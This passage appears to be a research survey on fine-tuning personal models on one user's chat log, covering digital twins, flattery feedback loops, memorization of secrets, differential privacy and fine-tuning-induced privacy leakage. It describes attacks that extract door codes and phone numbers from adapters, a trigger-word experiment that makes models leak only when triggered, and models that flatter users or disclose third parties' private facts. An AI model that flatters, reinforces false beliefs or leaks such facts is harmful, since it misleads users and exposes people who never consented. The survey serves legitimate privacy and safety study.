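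In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on the same people. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. They also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers across people, which shows whether the people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

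| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record helped the twins predict how people ranked relative to one another, but hardly brought the twins' answers closer to people's actual answers. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Where the record doesn't settle a question, the model seems to give its usual answer, adjusted for demographics. Peng and colleagues tried fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the survey data, but the ordinary GPT-4.1 gave their best results.

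Newer models have helped only modestly. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared twins with people on 12 behavioural experiments. It found a median correlation of 0.028 between a twin's response and that of the person it modelled, after removing the average effect of the experiment. On a task about political parties, where a respondent's own party should have made prediction easier, the correlation was 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.222 for GPT-5.4.

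Choosing the evidence more carefully can help too. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-nano's share of exact predictions about whether people would buy products at given prices rose from 57.3% with the whole survey to 62.3% with a learned selection of evidence.

Twins are especially poor at reproducing the mistakes of the people they model. Toubia and colleagues found that when asked to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8% of twins gave the correct number. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that was risky but safer than the disease, compared with 4% of twins. The adapters that Wigbels and colleagues trained on people's browsing also moved away from those people's mistakes.

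Falling back on general knowledge is a failure in a copy of the tenant but an advantage in an assistant, because that knowledge may include more about insurance than she knows. Her false belief about notice is more dangerous because the log contains confident replies that build on it, and training on those replies works against what the model learned earlier.

### Retraining on chats with the retrained model

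Suppose the tenant trains a model on her log, talks to it for a year, and trains the next version on the chats she kept. In the earlier illustration, she was 1.5 times as likely to keep a flattering chat as any other, which raised the flattering share from 30% to 39%. If the new model also flatters her 39% of the time and she keeps choosing the same way, the next saved log will be 49% flattering, and the one after that 59%.

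Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5. After k rounds, the flattering share f satisfies

f / (1 − f) = 1.5ᵏ · 0.3 / 0.7

As before, the numbers are invented and each chat contains one reply. The calculation also assumes that each model trains only on the chats saved from the previous model and copies their share of flattery exactly, and that the tenant's preference never changes. If the models copied that share less closely, flattery would grow more slowly.

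Mixing in a fixed set of replies from the original assistant, 30% of them flattering, changes the result:

| Round | Saved chats only | 10% original replies | 50% original replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| 2 | 49% | 46% | 37% |
| 3 | 59% | 54% | 38% |
| Eventually | 100% | 80% | 40% |

A small share of original replies mostly delays the increase in flattery, while a large share stops it early. Neither brings flattery below the original 30%. Doing so would require replies that someone had checked and corrected.

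Theoretical work supports the general pattern. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly training a model on outputs its users selected optimizes it for their preferences, even if nobody trains on ratings directly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that preferences stay fixed and models people as coming to like what they see more of. When training uses only user-selected outputs, whichever output has an early advantage eventually takes over, but adding enough outside reference data makes the system settle into the same state wherever it starts.

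Retraining can also lose variety by chance. Model collapse is the gradual decline of a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. Suppose the assistant suggests mediation in 1% of its replies about disputes. A log of 100 replies about disputes has a 37% chance of containing no mention of mediation, and a model that fitted that log perfectly would never suggest it. The next log would then contain none either, unless the tenant brought it up.

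Keeping the original human data limits the damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when generated data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. Too much generated data still harms the model, however. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating data this way can produce a worse final model than training on real data alone.

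The tenant should therefore add new chats to her old data rather than replace it. But a model wrote the assistant's replies from the start, so even her first log contains little human text. Her new messages add some each year, which makes complete collapse less likely than in experiments that train a model only on its own output. But these messages aren't fully independent of the model, because she writes them in response to it.

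### How the loop can change the user

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested how people and AI influence each other's judgments. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their judgments chose it 65% of the time.

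New participants then judged each set themselves, saw the model's judgment, and could change their answer. Before they started working with the model, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they were working with it, they chose "more sad" in 56.3% of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's judgment of that set, and in 61.4% by the last block. The bias didn't grow when people took the model's place in the chain.

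The model exaggerated the bias because the human labels were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points, but when they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. A user's choices about which chats to keep are probably inconsistent too, so a small preference for flattery could have a larger effect than the earlier illustration suggests.

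The experiment is good evidence that each half of the loop can happen, but it didn't run the full loop with one person. One group trained the model and a different group learned from it, and the model classified images rather than holding conversations. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgments, so the harm depends on what the model has learned.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a loop could entrench a false belief. Suppose the tenant suspects that she can withhold rent without notice. Her model learns this from her and repeats it. She takes the reply as a second opinion and writes about it more confidently. The next model learns from what she wrote, so her one guess has been counted as evidence several times.

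In their mathematical model, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives a user's beliefs and λ₂ is how much weight each user gives the AI's. A value of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally trustworthy to one's own. With N − 1 users and one AI, everyone becomes confident in a false belief when

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, values just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. With a single user, lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. By this measure, one person with a personal model is harder to lock in than a crowd sharing one AI. But a model trained only on its user gives that user's beliefs great weight, and Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization only shrinks the echo chamber to one person. Their analysis also leaves out fact-checking and the AI's information from other sources, which both work against lock-in.

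Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence when they measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in real messages to ChatGPT models. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates. Among individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two of those results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain what caused the drops. The models were also trained on many people's data, so the results are weak evidence of how fast one person's own model would narrow their thinking.

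### Wanting one's own outlook amplified

Some users will see nothing wrong with this, since they want a model that shares their outlook and may welcome what researchers call perspective sycophancy. Gwern argues that a personal model should guide its user only in ways that come from the user. A standard chatbot isn't neutral either, because a company chose its values and manners.

This argument is strong for values and taste but much weaker for facts. If the tenant thinks tenants deserve more protection, her model doesn't obviously need to argue the landlord's side in every letter. But a model that repeats her mistake about the notice period could get her evicted, and she presumably doesn't want that mistake reinforced.

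The loop reinforces the chats she kept, which may reflect what was pleasant to read on a bad evening more than what she believes after thinking about it. Gwern says a personal model should help its user develop their ideals and personality, not remain a static copy. Gwern accepts gradual drift in values as long as it is too slow to matter much within one lifetime, and suggests that the model can keep asking the user, though whether this works depends on what it asks.

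### Asking the user well-chosen questions

Active learning means letting a model choose the examples it learns from, as in Gwern's proposal that a personal model should question its user. Gwern suggests training several versions of the model and asking the user about points on which their answers differ. He also suggests having a model read an essay or interview, think of many questions, write several possible answers to each, and ask the most interesting question.

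Asking the tenant questions can reveal a preference sooner than waiting for it to show up in her log. Suppose she would move out if her rent rose above some figure between $1,000 and $2,000. Her log may record only one rent increase a year, but a model that asks about $1,500 and then keeps halving the remaining range can find the figure to within a dollar in ten questions, if she answers consistently. Few preferences are that orderly, and people's answers about hypothetical choices don't always match what they do.

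*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a related system, in which a digital twin filled in survey answers for crowd workers when its confidence was above 75% and otherwise passed the question to the worker. The survey format was simple, but the twin still passed on nearly half the questions. It answered the other 51.1% itself, and those answers differed from the workers' own by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale.

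Asking the tenant questions would help with some blind spots more than others. One question could establish whether she cut the photographs from her letter because she disagreed or because the letter was too long. For subjects she has never raised, such as insurance, nothing in her log would prompt a question, but the model could take its questions from an outside list, such as the contents page of a renters' guide. False premises are the hardest case, because nothing would prompt the model to ask about a mistake it shares with the tenant. Even if it did ask about the notice period, she would repeat the mistake. Finding the mistake takes a source outside the conversation, such as the tenancy law.

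## What the model memorizes word for word

The tenant's log contains her sister's phone number, the code for her building's front door, and her own address, which appears in dozens of letters. Fine-tuning can store such strings in the model's weights, and someone who never saw the log may be able to extract them.

### Two definitions

Under the stricter definition, a model has memorized a string if some prompt makes it write the string. Researchers usually prompt with the prefix, the text that came just before the string in the training data. If "The door code is" leads the model to write the tenant's real code, the code is extractable.

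Under the looser definition, a model has memorized a string if training on the string made the model better at predicting it. Measuring this requires a reference model that didn't train on the string, since a model may predict a common name or a famous address well without training on the log. *TRAP* (2026) splits a set of sensitive documents in half, fine-tunes one model on each half, and uses each model as the reference for the other. If only one model predicts a phone number well, it probably learned the number from its own half.

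A model can meet the looser definition without meeting the stricter one. It may give the door code a far higher probability than a random code and still never write it.

### Why a personal log is a hard case

Personal logs are small, so trainers tend to make several passes, or epochs, over them. In three epochs, an address that appears in 20 letters counts toward the loss 60 times. Removing near-duplicate conversations doesn't solve this repetition, because the 20 letters may otherwise be quite different.

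Logs are also full of rare strings, such as names, passwords and account numbers. Knowing English doesn't help a model predict a password, so the model can reduce its loss on the password only by memorizing it. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models are especially likely to memorize unusual text, which is also more likely to be private.

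### The canary test

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the standard test for memorization in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). The trainer invents a secret, such as a random six-digit code, and puts it into the training data. This planted secret is the canary. After training, the trainer gives the model the canary's prefix, notes the probability of every possible code, and ranks the codes from most to least probable. The canary's exposure, in bits, is

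exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true string)

There are a million six-digit codes. If the canary ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or 19.9 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 10.0 bits, and if it ranks 500,000th, its exposure is 1 bit.

*Secrets Everywhere* (2026) describes an exposure of 0 as no memorization, but only the code ranked last scores 0. A code that wasn't in the training data has a random rank, so its exposure averages about 1.4 bits. The trainer should therefore compare the canaries' exposure with that of similar codes left out of the training data.

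The true code can have high exposure even if the model rarely writes it. It can rank first among a million possible codes and still have a probability of only 1%.

### Repetition and training settings

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often a string has to appear in the training data before a model will write it. They trained rank-16 adapters for four small models on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. After three epochs, they gave each model the text before a string and checked whether its continuation contained it.

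| Appearances in the data | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Each row covers different strings, so the researchers also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 strings at several levels of repetition. The share they extracted rose from 0% when each string appeared once to 98% when each appeared fifty times.

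Gemma 3's figures are low, but it memorized much more in separate runs where Noor and colleagues chose settings to make each model do its tasks well. It reproduced 93.6% of the strings that had appeared ten times and 29.8% of those that had appeared only once, although the second figure varied a lot between runs. A hobbyist who adjusts the settings until the model sounds right could easily end up with this much memorization.

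The experiment made extraction easier in one respect than it would be with a personal log. Nearly half of the other training examples asked the models to list the private details in a passage, so the models had practice in writing such details.

### Where the secret appears

Repeating a secret causes much less memorization if the model can copy the secret from its input. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' messages and include a four-digit reference code in its replies. When the customer's message contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after the code had appeared 64 times. The model had learned to copy whatever code it was given. When the researchers blacked out the code in the message but left it in the reply, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances.

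A similar difference probably exists within the tenant's log. If she types her address and asks for a letter, the model can learn to copy the address from her message. If the old assistant took the address from a stored note that the export leaves out, the model can only predict it by memorizing it. Training the model to predict her own messages has the same problem, because her phone number and passwords first appear there. A model trained to imitate her may therefore memorize more of her secrets than one trained to imitate the assistant, though nobody seems to have tested this on a real log.

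Excluding her messages from the loss doesn't fully protect them. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on German hospital records in which patients' names appeared only in the input. Fine-tuning still made a 1-billion-parameter Llama model more confident in predicting those names. Given the 50 tokens before a name, the model wrote the right name only once, the same as before fine-tuning. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 91 in one run, but they covered only 15 different people both before and after.

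How often a name appeared in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. This weak link is compatible with the sharp rise that Noor and colleagues found, because their strings were part of the text the models learned to write.

### Timing and model size

When a string appears during training also affects how strongly the model memorizes it. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B each canary eight times. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, stayed constant, median exposure was 3.7 bits for canaries in the first fifth of training and 13.3 bits for those in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell towards zero, the medians were 8.8 and 1.3 bits. A personal model that keeps training at a constant learning rate would therefore be most likely to reveal what its user typed recently.

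Repeated secrets can also make other secrets easier to recover. In a model that reads screenshots, adding canaries that appeared 8 or 16 times raised the median exposure of single-appearance canaries from 4.1 to 7.0 bits. A log full of repeated account numbers might have the same effect on a password that appears once. Planting many canaries can also change the exposure they are meant to measure.

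Larger models generally memorize more of their original training data, but this is less consistent in fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues found that larger models could produce more of the names in the hospital records even before being fine-tuned on those records. Fine-tuning tended to increase the number of names produced by models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, but did not consistently do so for models with 8 to 12 billion.

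### Whether an adapter memorizes less

Some evidence suggests that models memorize much less when trained with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers, let them write 1,000 passages freely, and ran a plagiarism detector on the results. When each paper appeared 20 times in the data, more than half of the passages from a fully fine-tuned model paraphrased a training paper. With LoRA, plagiarism stayed close to zero at every model size and level of repetition. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports up to ten times less memorization of medical records with LoRA, though the reduction was smaller for a Mistral model than for a Llama model of the same size.

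Yet Noor and colleagues extracted every string that had appeared 50 times from two of their LoRA models. Much of the difference is probably due to the method of attack. Wang and Li looked for training text in whatever the model wrote, while Noor and colleagues supplied the exact words that came before each secret, which can expose memorized text that Wang and Li's search would miss.

How much an adapter memorizes may also depend on which layers it covers. Wang and Li describe adapters on a model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Noor and colleagues also adapted the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found that feed-forward adapters store about 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size in a small test model, and more than four times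 as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

One experiment measured storage by training adapters on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting it must come from memorization. In the small test model, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. The figure for full fine-tuning is close to the 3.6 bits per parameter that *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated for models trained from scratch. Between ranks 1 and 16, the adapters' total storage grew slightly faster than the rank.

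A rank-16 LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million trained parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a figure extrapolated from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, it could hold 80 million bits (10 megabytes), equivalent to about three million random eight-digit numbers. LoRA's lower capacity therefore does not prevent it from memorizing one person's passwords.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses only part of that capacity, but it can still store secrets. Tan, Du and Feng planted eight-digit numbers in data for a question-answering task and trained a rank-4 adapter for three epochs. Each number contained 26.4 bits of information. The adapter stored an average of 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. Storing 4.5 bits makes the true number about 23 times as probable as a random guess,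 which is far from enough to reveal it. Reinforcement learning stored none of these numbers, because the model never guessed one and so was never rewarded for it.

Szep and colleagues found that people could extract more distinct names from an adapter with eight times the rank, but not more names in total. Wang and Li recommend moderate dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter during training. Dropout made the output less similar to the training text with little loss of quality.

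### Extraction and membership inference

An extraction attack tries to make a model reproduce text from its training data. The attacker supplies likely prefixes, collects the continuations and looks for those to which the model assigns unusually high probability. Brown and colleagues describe an early attack on GPT-2 that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number.

Membership inference attacks try to determine only whether a given text was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports a score of 0.775 for such attacks on models fine-tuned with LoRA under conservative settings. This means the attack ranks a text from the training data above one that wasn't in it 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

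Knowing that a sentence was in the training data may reveal little if the model was trained on text from millions of people. The tenant's model was trained on her conversations, so knowing that a sentence was in its data may reveal that she discussed a particular illness or planned to break her lease. However, the attacker needs a good guess at the wording, and replay data makes the inference less certain.

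Membership inference is a poor guide to extraction. In some of Noor and colleagues' runs, one membership score separated training strings from unseen ones almost perfectly, at over 0.96. Across the main experiments, the same score was barely better than chance at predicting which training strings the model would write, at 0.544. Exposure was a better predictor, at 0.689, but still missed many of them. A trainer who wants to know whether the door code can be extracted should therefore try to extract it, as well as measure exposure on canaries.

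### Who could exploit memorized text

Anyone the tenant lets use the model can try to extract text from it. The attacker in the experiments usually knows the exact words that come before a secret. This is unrealistic for most strangers, but less so for an ex-partner or colleague, who may know how the tenant signs her letters and which bank she uses.

If the underlying model is public, someone who steals the adapter can load it, read the probabilities directly and score all million candidates for a six-digit code. An exposure of 19.9 bits is then enough to reveal the code, even if the model would never write it in a chat. The adapter is also easy to copy, since 40 million numbers at two bytes each take up about 80 megabytes. Tan, Du and Feng note that people often share adapters on their own, so some owners may publish one without realizing what it can contain.

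A company that hosts the training usually has the log too, so memorization reveals little that it can't already see. Memorization matters more if the company deletes the log but keeps the model, or if another company later acquires the model.

Brown and colleagues see promise in fine-tuning a model on a person's own device for that person's use alone, because this removes most of the privacy risk to the user. The tenant's model would meet the condition of private use when she asks it questions at home. But she also uses it to write to her landlord, so memorized text could reach him without anyone attacking the model.

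### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one part of the training data can affect the result. As Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) define it in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, a training method A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set of possible results S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one privacy unit. The unit might be a message or all the messages from one person. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

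Suppose the tenant typed a random four-digit PIN in one message and the privacy unit is a single message. If the model were not trained on that message, an attacker would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, training on the message can raise that chance to at most about 2.8 in 10,000, whatever the attack.

The usual way to limit memorization is DP-SGD, which computes an update from each training example, shrinks any update above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Noor and colleagues tried it with ε = 5 and extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, even for strings that had appeared 50 times. Limiting the size of the updates without adding noise didn't reliably prevent extraction.

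The noise also made the models worse at their tasks. On a test with three possible answers, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy fell from 78.8% with ordinary training to 47.4%, and Gemma 2 2B's fell from 86.5% to 73.8%. DP-SGD gave weaker protection in Szep and colleagues' experiments, where it reduced the number of names produced by their 1-billion-parameter model but didn't consistently do so at 8 billion parameters.

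### Choosing what to protect

The formula gives a useful guarantee only after the trainer decides what counts as one unit. Brown and colleagues say the original definition was meant to protect everything one user contributes. In a dataset with many users, this lets the model learn what they have in common while hiding what is particular to each.

With only one user, the comparison dataset D′ in user-level differential privacy is an empty log. Suppose a model trained without the user's data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing convincingly in her voice. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a model trained on her whole log has at most a 2.7 in 1,000 chance, so the privacy guarantee prevents it from learning what it was supposed to learn about her.

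Protecting single messages avoids this problem but gives little protection to information that recurs. If a secret appears in k messages, the basic guarantee for it weakens from ε to kε. If the tenant mentions her sister in 300 messages and trains with ε = 1, the limit on what the model can reveal about her sister becomes e³⁰⁰, which is effectively no limit. Chua and colleagues note that tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, but information spread over hundreds of messages would still have far weaker protection than information in one.

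Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 for each example, so by the same calculation, the basic guarantee for a string that appears 50 times has an ε of 250. They didn't extract any such string, which is encouraging evidence about the attacks they tried, but an ε of 250 doesn't guarantee that another attack would fail.

Chua and colleagues tested privacy protection for whole users on emails from the energy company Enron, treating each sender as the unit to protect. Half the senders had written two emails or fewer, while one had written 5,049. In one method, the researchers kept at most ten emails per sender. Perplexity, where lower is better, rose from 19.5 without privacy to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. Another method averages the updates from many senders, which also reduces the effect of the noise added for privacy, but a personal log has no other users to average over.

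Even treating each sender as a unit protects only the people who sent the emails. Brown and colleagues found an Enron employee who had emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague. The wife never sent an email in the dataset, so she gets no protection of her own, and the tenant's sister is in the same position.

The sister would be better protected if the privacy unit were everything in the log about her. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* calls this ideal "secret-level" privacy, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, also says that protecting users can still leave secrets exposed. But somebody would first have to find every message that gives the secret away. If the sister is getting divorced, those messages could include a question about who will have the children at Christmas, which mentions neither her name nor the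 divorce.

*PIMENTO* (2026) tries to address the lack of clear units in text by turning the text into a database before applying privacy rules. That could help with questions about the text, such as how many messages mention a divorce, but a model can't learn to write like the tenant without the messages themselves. Removing sensitive messages before training is the more practical way to protect her sister, though it will miss some.

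## How training on personal conversations weakens judgment about what to disclose

A personal model can give secrets away even if every secret was removed from the log before training, because it also reads private information during use. Suppose the user asks for a letter to her landlord about a repair, and the model mentions her sister's divorce, which it has just read about in her stored notes. Differential privacy wouldn't have prevented this, since it limits what the weights reveal about the training data, and the divorce was in the model's context.

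Fine-tuning can make such mistakes more common, even when the training data looks harmless.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of its setting. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) lists the five parts of a flow that these norms cover. In the letter to the landlord, they are:

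- the data subject, whom the information is about (the sister);
- the sender (the tenant, through her assistant);
- the recipient (the landlord);
- the type of information (a divorce);
- the transmission principle, or the terms on which the information passes (the sister told the tenant in confidence).

Changing any one of these can change whether the disclosure is acceptable. If the sister asks the tenant to write to her divorce lawyer, the letter has to mention the divorce. A list of forbidden facts therefore can't replace judgment about each message.

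### Two tests of disclosure

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 493 scenarios based on US privacy regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowdworkers. In each, an assistant has gathered information from tools such as email and a calendar and is about to send a message. For example, John wants to email his manager, and his calendar shows he is talking to other companies about a job.

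Researchers can ask a model whether it would be acceptable to include sensitive information in a message, or have it write the message and check what it discloses. The two methods can give very different results. GPT-4 answered 98% of the questions correctly but leaked sensitive information in 26% of the messages it wrote.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested only what models write. The researchers gave each model an invented person's profile, with 147 facts on average, and asked for messages to recipients such as a doctor, an employer or a landlord. GPT-5 had labelled facts as necessary or inappropriate for each message, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones. Over about 46 tasks per person, with five attempts at each, GPT-5 revealed 25.1% of the facts in at least one message where they didn't belong, and Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1%. One model told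 a landlord, in a message negotiating a lease, that the user's nursing licence had been suspended.

These models were given the facts as context and had no personal fine-tuning, so some leakage is normal even before training. The risk also grows with the number of messages. A fact with a 1% chance of leaking into any one letter has a 33% chance of appearing in at least one of 40 letters.

### Training a model to be proactive

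Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, tested whether fine-tuning makes disclosure worse. They define privacy collapse as a rise in the average probability of a leak,

E[P_tuned(leak | C) − P_original(leak | C)] > τ

while scores on standard tests of safety and ability hardly change. Here C is a situation containing sensitive information, and τ is a threshold above zero.

Their main experiment used 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two replies that did the task equally well. In one example, the user asks about their last appointment. Both replies give the doctor's name, the date and the time. The proactive reply then adds that the user had been discussing back pain, so the assistant has found some articles about it, while the cautious reply then only asks whether the user needs anything else. The researchers trained one copy of each model on the proactive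 replies and another on the cautious ones, then asked both copies the PrivacyLens questions.

| Model | Correct before training | After proactive replies | After cautious replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

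Goel and colleagues report that proactive training lowered scores by an average of 70.2% relative to each model's original score. GPT-4.1's fall from 91.1% to 5.6%, for example, counts as a 94% drop. They describe the effect of cautious training as under 1.5%, but their own scores show relative drops of 14% to 17% in three of the six models. Proactive training still did much more damage in every model, so the main comparison holds.

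The researchers had GPT-4o mini write the proactive replies, with instructions to make them seem helpful while crossing "contexts without asking" and to record which privacy norm each one violated. Training on these replies predictably made the model less careful. It is more surprising that the habit carried over to the test scenarios, which involve telling other people about the user. In the appointment example, the assistant shares the information only with the user.

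On CIMemories, where the models wrote messages, scores fell much less, by 15% on average. In one case, a user wanted to ask a team lead for a different project. The original GPT-4.1 gave general reasons, while the proactive version mentioned the user's reduced hours, performance in a certification course and "licensing situation". About three quarters of this model's leaks involved stored personal identifiers that the task didn't require, mostly home addresses. The rest gave an otherwise appropriate recipient too much medical or legal detail.

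### Lost judgment or a habit of saying yes

The large drops on PrivacyLens are hard to interpret because the correct answer to every question is "no". Guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-4o mini's 1.6% suggests that it answered "yes" almost every time. It may have become worse at judging what is private, more likely to say "yes" to any question, or more likely to pick the first option, which was always "yes". Adding scenarios where sharing is acceptable and swapping the order of the options would help separate these explanations.

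A model's answers about privacy can change a lot while what it discloses barely changes. In an earlier study, when Shao and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to protect privacy, its score on questions about privacy rose from 31.4% to 71.8%, but the share of its messages that leaked private information fell only from 21.3% to 20.5%.

The 15% drop on CIMemories is probably a better guide to how a personal model would write, but this evidence also has weaknesses. Goel and colleagues used 100 scenarios, and GPT-5-nano, a small model, judged which facts were inappropriate to disclose and whether each reply revealed them. Two people checked 30 of the replies and agreed on 93.3%. The researchers say GPT-5-nano matched the human labels in most cases but give no exact figure.

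### Emotional conversations and other ordinary data

Goel and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on existing datasets, using 3,000 examples from each. These datasets are more like a personal log because nobody wrote them to cross boundaries.

| Training data | Relative drop in GPT-4o mini | Relative drop in GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
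| The same, with irrelevant demographic details about the user | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Customer support conversations | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

Training on school mathematics lowered scores by only 1.7%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drops. Irrelevant personal details made the drops larger, even though the assistant in the training data never misused them. But more personal information doesn't always mean a larger drop. In GPT-4o mini, demographic and financial details together lowered scores less than demographic details alone.

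The emotional conversations could have their effect partly by teaching the model to say yes, since sympathetic replies tend to be agreeable. This explains the effect of the code less easily. Goel and colleagues suggest that code that prints every variable and a proactive assistant both teach a model to treat any available information as fit to share.

Ordinary safety tests would not have detected the change. After the models were trained on the emotional or customer support conversations, their scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents comply with harmful requests, moved by at most 2%. Their scores on commonsense questions stayed level or improved.

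A test can also miss the problem if it uses the wrong prompt. Goel and colleagues trained four models on data in which replies were proactive only when the user's message began with a trigger word. On PrivacyLens, the models leaked more with the trigger word and behaved normally without it. This result, like the prompt-dependent effects of subliminal learning, is a reason to test a personal model with the system prompt and notes it will have in everyday use.

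Goel and colleagues presented the study in July at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. No other team appears to have repeated it. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* provides the closest independent evidence. In it, Choudhari and Singh trained open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages. When the training data contained personal details, the models sometimes gave out sensitive identifiers in reply to philosophical questions. This supports the idea that training on ordinary conversations can make a model less careful about what it discloses, although memorization may also have contributed.

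Their safety results conflict with those of Goel and colleagues. The share of harmful requests that the models firmly refused fell from 42.6% to less than 10%. A small open model may therefore get worse at refusing harmful requests as well as at judging what to disclose, in which case a standard safety test would at least reveal a problem.

### What changed inside the model

To look for a cause, Goel and colleagues examined Llama 3 8B before and after proactive training. They used a technique called the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at each layer into the probabilities it would give if it had to answer at that point. Over 50 PrivacyLens scenarios, they calculated

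P(withhold) − P(disclose)

at every layer. The original model was undecided in the early layers and settled on withholding near the end. In the proactive model, the difference stayed near zero through most of the network and favoured disclosure in the final layers.

They then applied the persona-vector method to answers that withheld information and answers that disclosed it, to find a privacy direction in each model. They compared the two models' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when directions match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity fell sharply from about layer 25 and reached −0.75 in the last layer. For a commonsense-reasoning direction computed the same way, the similarity stayed close to 1 in all layers. Goel and colleagues conclude that the training overwrote privacy norms in the late layers and left general reasoning intact.

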